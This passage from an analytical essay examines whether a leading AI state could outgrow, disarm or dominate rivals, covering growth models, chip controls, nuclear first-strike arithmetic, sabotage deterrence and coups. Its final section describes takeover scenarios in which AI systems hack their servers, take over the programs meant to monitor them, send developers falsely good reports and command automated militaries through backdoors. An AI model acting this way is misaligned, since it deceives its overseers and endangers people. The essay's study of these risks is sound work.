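| 10 | 43 | 25 | 63% | 4% and 2.5% |
| 20 | 75 | 33 | 69% | 7.5% and 3% |
| 30 | 300 | 50 | 86% | 30% and 5% |
| 33 | 3,000 | 59 | 98% | 300% and 6% |

The smaller country follows the same path as the larger one, about 17 years behind. That delay matters little while both economies grow at 2% or 3% a year, but it leaves the smaller country very far behind once the leader's output rises tenfold in three years.

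The equation cannot hold forever, because it gives the leader infinite output a few months after year 33. Actual growth would slow as materials ran short or technology reached its limits. Davidson's argument requires only that output double every couple of years for a time. At today's growth of about 3%, a country with a 50% larger economy is roughly 14 years ahead. If it kept that 14-year lead until output was doubling every two years, it would be seven doublings ahead and have 128 times its rival's output.

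Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth significantly. One reason for doubt is that some work may be hard to automate. Suppose a product takes ten hours of human labour, and AI takes over nine of them at almost no cost. Output per worker rises tenfold and then stops rising, because the last hour of work still takes an hour. Other countries that adopted the same AI would get the same tenfold gain, and the leader's share would fall back to where it began. So the argument holds only if machines can do nearly all human work, including building more machines.

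Fast growth alone would not be enough either. If both countries in the example grew at a steady 30% a year, the larger one would still have 60% of the total.

### Trade and foreign suppliers

In the equation, each country grows alone, but countries that trade benefit from one another's growth. Suppose the leader has an output of 30, and two other countries have 20 each and trade freely with each other but not with the leader. Together they start with 40, so they grow faster than the leader. After 20 years, their combined output is 200 and the leader's is 75. Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else, because otherwise the others can form a larger trading bloc.

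The United States produces about a quarter of world output. Davidson thinks AI could plausibly raise that share above half, and points out that Britain's share grew eightfold between 1500 and 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce about 70% of the world total. The same gain would give China two thirds. Britain's growth is weak support for this, because it took four centuries and raised Britain's share only from 1% to 8%, a much smaller change than going from a quarter to about 70%.

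A group of countries could outgrow the rest of the world more easily than a single state could. The United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce slightly more than half of world output.

However, no country makes everything it needs. Making advanced chips takes many specialised steps in different countries, and American chip production depends on machines made by the Dutch company ASML. If the United States suddenly stopped trading, it would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows.

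Davidson replies that the leader might accept this loss. If ending trade cut everyone's output to a third, a country with more than half of the total would still have more than half. An economy doubling every year or faster would soon recover. The leader could also separate gradually, or threaten to separate to get trade terms that let it keep pulling ahead.

This reply works only if both sides lose about the same proportion of their output. Suppose the leader has an output of 60 and the rest of the world has 40. If both fall to a third, the leader keeps its 60% share. But if the leader falls to a third while the others, who can still trade among themselves, fall only to two thirds, the leader's output is 20, less than their combined output of about 27. A monopoly supplier could also demand a large share of the profits, since it could wait a few months and deal with the second-best AI developer.

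### How fast others could copy

Davidson finds the most convincing objection to be that other countries could copy the leader. Countries behind the frontier can imitate technology that the leader had to discover, which is how Japan and China grew so much faster than the United States in the twentieth century. AI developers copy one another too. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing power on each question. Davidson thinks the graph alone made similar models much easier to build. If a developer sells access to its model, rivals can also train their own models on its answers, and they can take apart any chip or robot they can buy.

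Ordinary business would spread the technology even if nobody stole anything. AI could supply designs and instructions in abundance, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by working with foreign manufacturers. In Davidson's example, American AI systems instruct German workers in making advanced robots in existing German factories. Those robots then build the next generation in Germany, and soon much of the new industry is abroad. If several American companies compete for the business, the German manufacturers may keep most of the profit.

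A commenter on the post objected that people copy at human speed. Suppose the leader's AI systems make progress 100 times as fast as people do, and human engineers need two years to copy a new product. By the time they finish, the leader has made 200 years' worth of progress. If the engineers have AI that makes them ten times as fast, they finish in about ten weeks, while the leader makes 20 years' worth of progress. If their AI is as good as the leader's, they finish in a week and are only two years' worth of progress behind, the same as if nobody had AI.

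So the disagreement is largely about how good the followers' AI would be. Davidson expected other countries to use Chinese models or buy access to American ones. He conceded that a six-month lead might make copying too slow while AI was improving fastest. But once software progress slowed, others would have nearly equal AI, and they might still catch up if industry then had years of growth ahead.

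### What a coup would add

The post's last objection is about the precedent the winners would set. Imagine 100 people who each control an equal share of the economy. Any 51 of them could trade only among themselves and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first group, and allied countries might refuse for the same reason.

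Davidson thinks the objection can fail in several ways. The members might take the risk anyway, as coup plotters do when they set a precedent for their own overthrow. A shared ideology such as democracy might hold them together, or AI might help them make binding promises. A single country faces less of this risk, because its government can stop part of the economy from breaking away.

Copying remains the main obstacle. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. The US government would have to block sales that would make Americans richer, over the sellers' protests. It would also have to shut out friendly democracies, which many Americans would find repugnant.

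A small group that had seized the government might be willing to do all this. If it wanted power for its own sake, it could try to raise its country's share of world output even if that made the country poorer for a time. Obedient AI systems running the government and much of the economy would give the group unusual control over what companies sold abroad. Forethought's earlier report used a coup mainly to explain who would command a dominant state. In this scenario, the coup also makes dominance more likely, because it removes domestic opposition to a policy that might produce it.

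The same coup could make the other condition harder to meet. The easiest way to start with more than half of world output is to bring in America's allies, but they might not stay in a bloc led by people who had just overthrown an elected government. Without them, the plotters would start with about a quarter of world output and need a very large lead in AI to make up the difference.

Davidson also considers whether one company could outgrow the world without seizing a state. A company could keep its technology to itself more easily than a state could, but it would start with far fewer factories and machines. Suppose it acquires $1 trillion of them and has nine months before a rival matches its AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's stock doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion in nine months. But Davidson estimates that soon after AI matches humans,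 the stock would double once a year, which would leave the company with $1.7 trillion. He later added that this was too pessimistic, because the company's AI would have improved much further before the nine months began, but he still thought such an economic takeover unlikely.

### How large the lead is in late 2026

All these arguments depend on how far ahead the leader is. Public evidence suggests that the United States leads by months. The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

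More recent figures mostly compare the best proprietary models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Because the best open-weight models are Chinese, these figures also give some indication of how far behind China is. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a public proprietary model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

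Other measures show a wider gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking skills at six to seven months in October 2026. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for tests they have seen. AI companies may also have better models that they have not released, and these comparisons would not include them.

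The value of a three-month lead depends on how fast economies are growing. If two countries follow the same path three months apart, the follower produces 16% less than the leader when output doubles every year, half as much when it doubles every three months, and an eighth as much when it doubles every month. The current American lead would therefore give little advantage at the speed Davidson expects soon after AI matches humans, unless the lead grew or the economy sped up a great deal.

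The American lead might grow, because the United States has far more computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu combined. In written testimony to Congress in April 2026, Kyle Chan compared Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years with the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone. Chinese developers have stayed close despite this, which is some evidence for Davidson's view that technology spreads easily.

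One way they have done so is distillation, or training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Another is renting American chips in foreign data centres, since US rules restrict the export of these chips to China. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets the rentals. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres now need a licence to use advanced chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The rule also requires licences for many chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, because buyers there might pass the chips on.

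Early reports suggest that these measures matter. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), unnamed sources say that the Chinese company Z.AI missed a November release date partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. They also say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

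Longer intervals between releases would widen the gap even if each new model were as competitive as the last. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that only one model scored higher on a leading index, by 58 to 55, when K3.1 Pro came out in October. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day for every day without a better open-weight model. A developer that starts two months behind would be about eight months behind just before its next release if releases are six months apart, and about 14 months behind if they are a year apart. The national gap need not grow as much, because other Chinese developers may release something better in the meantime.

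The controls show that an elected government will do some of what Davidson thought might require a coup. But they fall far short of the effort he describes. They target China and a few other countries, American companies still sell AI to most of the world, and Amazon has just let anyone download a model about six months behind the frontier.

### Energy from space

If growth eventually slows, the countries that fell behind can catch up, and even a leader with 90% of world output might lose its advantage. Davidson suggests that the leader could prevent this by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Once the technology exists to collect the rest, a country that controlled most of that energy could stay ahead permanently, because others could copy its technology but not its energy supply.

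It is less clear whether a country could use space to become dominant in the first place. If each country claimed a share of space that matched its share of world output, a country with 60% of output would still have 60% afterwards. It would increase its share only if the first to arrive could take nearly everything. Davidson thinks this is plausible but does not try to settle it. Other countries might also try to stop the leader if they expected it to dominate them, although the leader might find a way to credibly promise to respect their sovereignty.

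The leader's share of the sun's energy would depend heavily on when countries divided it. In the worked example, a division by output would give the leader 69% in year 20 and 98% in year 33. Weaker countries therefore have a reason to seek an agreement on space long before anyone can use most of the energy.

Even an overwhelming share of output would not by itself be a world takeover. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and perhaps a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dictate to either country, because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson's post deliberately leaves out military action. The commenter who thought copying would be too slow believed that even a small country could outgrow the world with a head start of months or years, but only if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. The smaller country in the example has 44% of the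 leader's output in year 20 and 2% in year 33, so it has good reason to resist early if it resists at all.

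## Could the leading AI state disarm its rivals before they stop it?

To turn overwhelming wealth into a world takeover, a country would have to destroy the other nuclear powers' weapons or stop them from reaching their targets. It would also have to finish before those powers attacked it or sabotaged its AI.

### Why a disarming attack must be almost perfect

A state can deter an attack without matching its enemy's arsenal if its surviving weapons could devastate the attacker. Strategists call this a second-strike capability, and they call an attack that destroys it a "splendid first strike".

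Suppose a state has 200 deliverable warheads, and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. On average, ten survive:

200 × 0.05 = 10

If an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each of 200 warheads, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of destroying all of them is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about one in 28,500.

In practice, many warheads share a launcher and survive or sink together. Suppose ten submarines carry the same 200 warheads, twenty each, and the attacker has a 95% chance of sinking each submarine. The average number of survivors is still ten, but the odds of a perfect attack are far better:

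| Chance of destroying each target | Average surviving warheads | Chance that none survives, 200 separate targets | Chance that none survives, ten submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 0.004% | 60% |
| 99% | 2 | 13% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% | 99% |

Even the attacker with a 60% chance of complete success has a 40% chance of facing at least twenty warheads.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when such a gamble pays. Let π be the probability that the first strike works, *D* the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* the cost of attacking. An attack is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than

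(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

With *D* at 100 and *I* at 1, the prize must exceed 102 to make a strike worthwhile if it has a 50% chance of working, 12 if the chance is 90%, and 2 if it is 99%. The last few percentage points of reliability therefore make attacking much more tempting.

The value of *D* depends on who is deciding. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that specialists disagree about whether destroying only part of a rival's arsenal matters. Most academics think that if even a tenth of Russia's weapons got through, the result would be so terrible that destroying the rest would hardly matter. American policymakers have long assumed that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A dictator who had just seized power might care less about losing cities than an elected president would. AI systems with copies in many countries might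 care less still, although they could not run without power stations and data centres.

### Submarines, trucks, networks and interceptors

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think AI is unlikely to end nuclear deterrence. According to Rodriguez, who interviewed them, they think even a 95% effective first strike would leave the stakes unchanged. Much of their case is about how many different things an attacker would have to do at once.

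Missile submarines are the hardest weapons to find. An attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean, where radar is nearly useless, for vessels so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, and direct fleets of underwater drones. Defenders could respond by jamming the sensors or playing recordings of submarines as decoys. The advantage sometimes shifts. Between the 1960s and the 1980s the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because they had to pass through the narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Even then, Winter-Levy says, its tracking was never good enough for a disarming first strike.

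Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks. AI is much better suited to finding these, because the United States already collects more images and signals than its analysts can examine. Software trained on pictures of the launchers could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to bomb. But countermeasures such as netting over roads, faster driving and decoys are cheap and don't require advanced AI. A state with 100 launchers and 400 convincing decoys forces an attacker to destroy 500 targets.

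An attacker could also try to block the order to retaliate. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks on command networks the most plausible way for AI to matter, and the hardest to assess. But these attacks might only delay retaliation, and an attacker can't test its malware on the real network without risking discovery. Some states have also prepared to retaliate without their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter with the prime minister's instructions, and the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to trigger retaliation automatically if an attack destroyed the leadership.

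Such arrangements protect deterrence but make accidents more likely. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* says the principle of keeping a "human in the loop" has no agreed definitions or accountability mechanisms behind it.

The attacker would rely on missile defence to stop any warheads that survived its first strike. Even if interceptors had a 90% chance of stopping each of ten surviving warheads, the chance of stopping all ten would be only about 35%. The defences might have to track hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound and destroy them in under half an hour. AI could help distinguish warheads from decoys, though decoys would probably remain cheaper than interceptors. Winter-Levy estimates that a system that might stop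 North Korea's arsenal would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years. A determined state could also bypass missile defence by smuggling a bomb into a port.

Nobody can rehearse the whole operation against a real enemy. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported with complete certainty where all of China's weapons were. The attacker would also have to disarm countries besides China. If it had a 90% chance of disarming each of the other eight nuclear powers, and the attempts were independent, it would have a 43% chance of disarming all of them. As with coups in several countries, the strikes would have to be nearly simultaneous.

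### When AI moves faster than the defence

Winter-Levy and Lalwani assume that defenders have time to respond. They concede that if AI went from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months, a rival's weapons could be vulnerable for periods. They think physics, slow bureaucracies and leaders' reluctance to gamble would still limit an attacker, but accept that very fast progress could change their conclusion.

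Strategic forces change slowly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. Attackers would also need years to build satellites, drones and interceptors, and rivals could watch them do it.

Better analysis of existing data could arrive much faster, and nobody outside the government would see it. A rival can put netting over its roads within weeks, but only if it knows it needs to. The greatest danger during fast AI progress may therefore be a sudden improvement in finding launchers rather than a new weapon.

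Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes the strongest case against Winter-Levy and Lalwani. Pimpale argues that deterrence has lasted because a disarming attack costs too much, and that AI could lower the cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, for example, the defender has to spend ten times as much as its enemy. Pimpale expects AI-assisted research to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. The leader could then afford radar satellites that detect submarines' wakes, underwater drones that follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, so an attack might kill tens of thousands of people rather than tens of millions, which would weaken the moral taboo against it.

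Pimpale's numbers don't quite support the conclusion. The illustration reverses the cost ratio between interceptor and missile by cutting the interceptor's price a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. A tenfold cut would only bring it down to the missile's price. In the accounts of the two rocket companies Pimpale uses, research and administration make up roughly half to 70% of spending. If AI made all of that free and changed nothing else, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the hundredfold cut would have to come from cheaper components and production, which Pimpale does expect.

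A rich enough leading state could manage without a better cost ratio, though. A country with 50 times its rival's output could easily afford to spend $10 on interceptors for every $1 the rival spent on missiles. Outgrowing the world could therefore be a step towards disarming it. The growth would have to come first, because a lead of a few months, such as the United States appears to have now, would run out before the leading state finished the satellites.

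Others expect a much more decisive advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Fearon, who doubts that AI could neutralise a nuclear deterrent, warns in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that it could still put weapons of mass destruction into many more hands. That would give anyone trying to rule the world more enemies to disarm.

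### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The American nuclear monopoly lasted from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* (1993) gives the declassified size of the stockpile for each year. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher numbers, but the declassified ones are probably more reliable.

| Year | Warheads, Department of Energy | Warheads, Gartner |
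|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

For most of this period the arsenal was too small to subdue a country as large as the Soviet Union. In early 1947 the United States had the parts for perhaps seven bombs, none of them fully assembled. Each bomb needed its own B-29, a propeller-driven aircraft, to carry it past Soviet air defences. The Soviet Union had recently lost about 27 million people in a war without surrendering. Even without nuclear weapons, its army might also have retaliated by overrunning much of Western Europe. The stockpile was growing quickly by 1949, when the United States built 123 warheads, but by then the monopoly was nearly over.

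The nuclear monopoly also gave Washington surprisingly little power to coerce. Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June the Soviet Union began a blockade of West Berlin that lasted almost eleven months. The Americans responded with an airlift. A threat to destroy Moscow over Berlin would have been hard to believe.

American leaders were reluctant to use their advantage anyway. Winter-Levy says they doubted the public would tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack and did not want to start another war. In 1946 they instead proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union rejected the proposal. Norris (2013) finds in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* that the Soviet Union eventually matched each later American advance too, so the United States could never exploit its superiority.

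A leading AI state that could mass-produce weapons might escape the shortage that limited the United States in 1947. It would still be subject to public opinion and its leaders' scruples, unless it was ruled by people who had seized power and no longer had to worry about either.

### Would rivals sabotage the leader first?

A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that if advanced AI endangered countries' ability to threaten a nuclear strike, they would take great risks to preserve it. They could, for example, attack the AI itself. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into dominance. States would threaten to sabotage any rival AI project that seemed to endanger their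 survival. Fear of sabotage would discourage every state from seeking dominance, much as fear of retaliation discourages nuclear war. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

The attacks could start with covert interference in a model's training and escalate to cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally attacks on unrelated targets. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the idea as a way to manage an urge to sabotage that states would have anyway. They argue that the right safeguards could turn this urge into a stable form of deterrence.

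Rivals would first have to notice the danger. Satellites can detect a missile test but not a model's abilities, which even its developers can't reliably predict. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that watching another country's progress is harder than the proposal assumes. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, adds that states may struggle to tell who carried out an attack. The proposal would let states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that a state would need those inspections to know when its threat applied.

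It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Hendrycks has suggested acting when thousands of AI systems are doing fully automated AI research, which he thinks would take months to produce a superintelligence. MIRI, a research institute that favours halting the development of superintelligence, thinks that may be too late to react. Developers could easily cross this line gradually, because each new model does a little more of the research than the last. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering, yet nobody has publicly treated this as a reason to attack.

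An attack might only delay a rival's AI project. Developers can restore a saved version of a damaged model. Even Stuxnet, the worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both carried on more slowly. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons.

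A delay might be enough, however, if the leader is only a few months ahead. Sabotage that delays a project by four months would erase a three-month lead and put the project behind, but would still leave twenty months of a two-year lead. Sabotage therefore works best in a close race, when the leader is furthest from dominating anyone, and worst when the lead is large.

The remaining worry is that sabotage would lead to war. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's bargaining model to rival states and concludes that if one is close to superintelligence, others may attack while they still can. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds that both a race and a system of mutual sabotage would raise the risk of nuclear escalation, but leaves open which is worse.

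Rendall and colleagues give reasons why the attack might never come. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research. But either might take much larger risks if it could see that the other's AI was improving explosively. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States risked nuclear war rather than accept a dangerous shift in the balance of power.

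Governments that take AI advice in such a crisis may find it harder to frighten one another into backing down. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude, play opposing sides in simulated nuclear crises. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions. The models faced no real destruction, so the result is weak evidence about how human leaders would behave.

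### How other nuclear powers might react to a coup

After a coup in the leading AI state, rivals might conclude that the state's lead was larger than they had thought, and they would know that its new rulers were willing to break the law for power. India went on alert after Pakistan's 1999 coup even though the generals had gained no new weapons.

An alert makes a disarming attack much harder. Suppose a rival has ten missile submarines, and an attacker is certain to destroy those in port but has an 80% chance of finding each one at sea. If three are at sea, the attacker has a 51% chance of destroying the whole fleet. If news of the coup leads the rival to send five more to sea, that chance falls to 17%.

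Rivals might also consider attacking. The formula for a first strike assumes that waiting is safe, but a state that fears domination has to count the cost of doing nothing. Suppose that sabotage has a 60% chance of removing the danger and otherwise leads to a war that costs 100. Including a cost of 1 for the operation itself, its expected cost is

1 + (0.4 × 100) = 41

Suppose a rival rates subjugation and war each as a loss of 100. If it thinks there is a 20% chance of subjugation, its expected loss from waiting is 20, and it waits. If a coup raises that chance to 50%, the expected loss rises to 50 and sabotage looks better. These numbers are invented, and real governments have been more cautious. When hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 and cut his communications, including his link to the Soviet nuclear forces, the United States waited. But nobody then thought the plotters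 were about to dominate the world.

The coup could also weaken the state's own forces. Officers who operate nuclear missiles might refuse orders from someone they considered a usurper, and the new rulers might dismiss the most experienced ones because they doubted their loyalty. Obedient machines would reduce this problem, but they could not replace allies. The United States uses warning radars in Greenland and Britain, and it relies on allies to help track submarines in the North Atlantic. Plotters in Washington who lost these allies would have fewer sensors and would also have to worry about Britain's and France's own nuclear weapons.

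Plotters could avoid all this if nobody knew that a coup had happened. A president who relied on secretly loyal AI systems might gain total control while appearing to govern normally. Foreign intelligence services watch Washington and Beijing closely, but they might see only the same leader giving orders to the same ministries. The plotters would keep the advantage of surprise, but they could not start building thousands of interceptors without attracting attention.

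The plotters would not have to start building these systems if the lawful government had already done so. Over ten or fifteen years, an elected government might deploy satellites, underwater drones and missile defences, and sincerely describe them as purely defensive. Its rivals might object but eventually accept them. Plotters who then took power quietly would inherit the ability to disarm those rivals, without the scruples that had kept the previous government from using it.

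This gives the leading state a reason to limit such weapons while it is still governed lawfully. Pimpale doubts that the state would accept an arms-control treaty, because only the weaker side would seem to gain. But a government worried about a coup would gain something too, since it could not be sure who would control those weapons next.

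## Could AI seize many states at the same time?

A government that automates its army could lose control of it even without a domestic coup. If the armies of every major power ran on the same software, or on different software with the same hidden flaw, whoever controlled that software or exploited that flaw could command all of them. The world would then have something like the common apparatus that makes a coup possible inside a single state, so an attacker would not have to outgrow, disarm or recruit the other states one at a time.

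### When orders stop working

Carl Shulman described how this could happen in the interview with Patel that also covered AI systems bargaining with governments. In this version, the AI systems also start by hacking their own servers, but then they take over the programs meant to monitor them and keep working as if nothing had happened. Their developers get good reports, so companies and governments conclude that they have made AI safe and give it more to do.

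The major powers distrust one another. People in each country argue that their country must not fall behind, because a power without robot factories would be helpless against one that had them. So each government approves the factories and, eventually, the weapons. Even a country that builds no robot army is exposed, since AI runs the industry that could produce one. The takeover itself might then consist of a government's largely automated forces disobeying an order.

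Even fairly cautious governments could end up vulnerable to AI seizing many states at once. Shulman thinks a country with a lead of a year or two could put off building dangerous robot armies, but might take the risk once others caught up. A close race therefore raises the risk of simultaneous takeovers, even though it makes it harder for any one country to outgrow or disarm the rest.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse list ways to take over an automated military, including backdoors, instructions from insiders and hacking. They add that hacking should appeal to a country's enemies because it can give the attacker command of the force as well as take it away from the defender. Coup plotters also gain command of a force, but they first have to persuade dozens of commanders that the others have already changed sides, while someone who controlled the software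 of an automated military would only have to change it.

Shulman's scenario explains why rivals would automate, but it assumes that all their AI systems are disloyal. When Patel asked whether AI could help the powers verify one another's intentions, Shulman replied that in this scenario every AI system in the world was already working against them. A simultaneous seizure could succeed only if three conditions hold. Armed forces must rely on AI to do the fighting, so that people could not fight on without it. Their AI systems must share a developer or a flaw, or be able to coordinate. And the problem must stay hidden until it is too late to fix.

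### How much armies depend on AI

Armies in 2026 still need a lot of people. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, a small Ukrainian or Russian drone typically needs three to six people to hit a target. They include a pilot, someone watching the sensors, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides whether to attack. CSIS finds that nobody has fielded a drone that can do the whole job alone, from planning its route to choosing its target, and that Russia's V2U comes closest. But the same paper later describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems, so it is evidently hard to decide which systems count as fully autonomous.

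Partly autonomous weapons are common. Ukraine fired more than 10,000 Hornets, which use AI to detect and track targets, into Russia in about three months (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). Some Russian strike drones recognise targets and steer themselves on the final approach, a Ukrainian specialist told the Australian publication The Strategist. A Ukrainian drone developer claims that in mid-2024 ten drones cut their radio link and killed Russian soldiers without any human deciding to attack, but this is unconfirmed (Small Wars Journal, 2026, *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine*).

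None of this comes close to an army that could fight its own government. A Hornet that attacked its own side could kill people, but soldiers still have to carry it to the launch site, and it destroys itself in its first attack. If this kept happening, the crews would stop launching Hornets. The missile submarines also still have human crews.

Armies now depend much more on software to know what is happening. CSIS estimates that drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine. The Ukrainian army uses about 400 types of drones, and CSIS thinks it could not manage them without Delta, a system that combines their reports with satellite images and other intelligence. If someone compromised such a system, the soldiers using it would still be loyal but might not know where the enemy was or which orders were real. The attacker could even use it to falsely report to every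 commander that the rest of the army had accepted new rulers, the impression coup plotters try to create with a broadcast.

Military dependence on autonomous systems is likely to grow. The Pentagon's office for autonomous warfare began in late 2025 with $225 million, and about $54 billion was requested for it for fiscal year 2027. A new Autonomous Warfare Command should reach its initial capability by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Small Wars Journal points out that a software update can greatly expand what an existing drone does, so counting new weapons may understate the change.

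### Whose AI the armies use

For a time, the US military relied on a single company's model, Anthropic's Claude, which it used inside Maven, Palantir's intelligence and targeting system. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, calls this reliance a mistake in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Anthropic wanted contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused and declared the company a supply-chain risk. By September 2026, it had moved about 90% of the classified work to other models. A federal appeals court upheld Anthropic's exclusion from military contracts that month, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026).

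Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that eight companies now have agreements to put AI on the Pentagon's classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. The Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) complains that the Pentagon has not told Congress or the public how it uses their products.

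Even less is public about China's military suppliers. In 2025 the state arms maker Norinco advertised a military vehicle that used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A year earlier, researchers with ties to the Chinese army described a military question-answering tool built on Llama, a model that the American company Meta let anyone download. A Chinese military system can therefore be built on an American model, although that version of Llama was far too weak to plot anything.

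Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another, could create another link between American and Chinese models. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* describes the US government's efforts to stop distillation. It is unclear whether the imitating model would acquire a hidden loyalty along with the original's skills.

Militaries mostly use separate systems to direct fighting. Ukraine has Delta, while Russia uses Glaz/Groza and is building an equivalent of Delta called Svod. The United States has Maven, but its army, navy and air force are each developing their own systems, and many drone makers supply their own control software. No company is known to supply software that all nine nuclear powers' forces depend on.

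Allies share more military systems than rivals do. The maker of the Hornet also demonstrated it during a US Marine exercise in California in July 2026, and NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025. One compromise might therefore affect several NATO members at once, but it would be much less likely to affect both the United States and Russia.

CSIS regards the American fragmentation as a weakness and wants one layer of software that could direct any drone from any service. This would probably help the United States fight, but an attacker who compromised the software could affect every service at once, so units would need some way to operate without it.

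### Would separately built systems act together?

AI systems from different companies can have the same fault even if they share no parts. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has documented dozens of cases of misbehaving agents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The companies train their models in broadly similar ways, so similar faults are unsurprising. But misbehaviour such as cheating on a task is very different from plotting against a government.

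Disobedience in every country would not be enough either, because nine disloyal militaries could have different aims, just as the Sahel's coups produced three separate juntas. Shulman allows that AI factions that coordinated badly might destroy one another, and that some might act early because they expected newer models to replace them. An early attempt by one system would warn governments about the rest.

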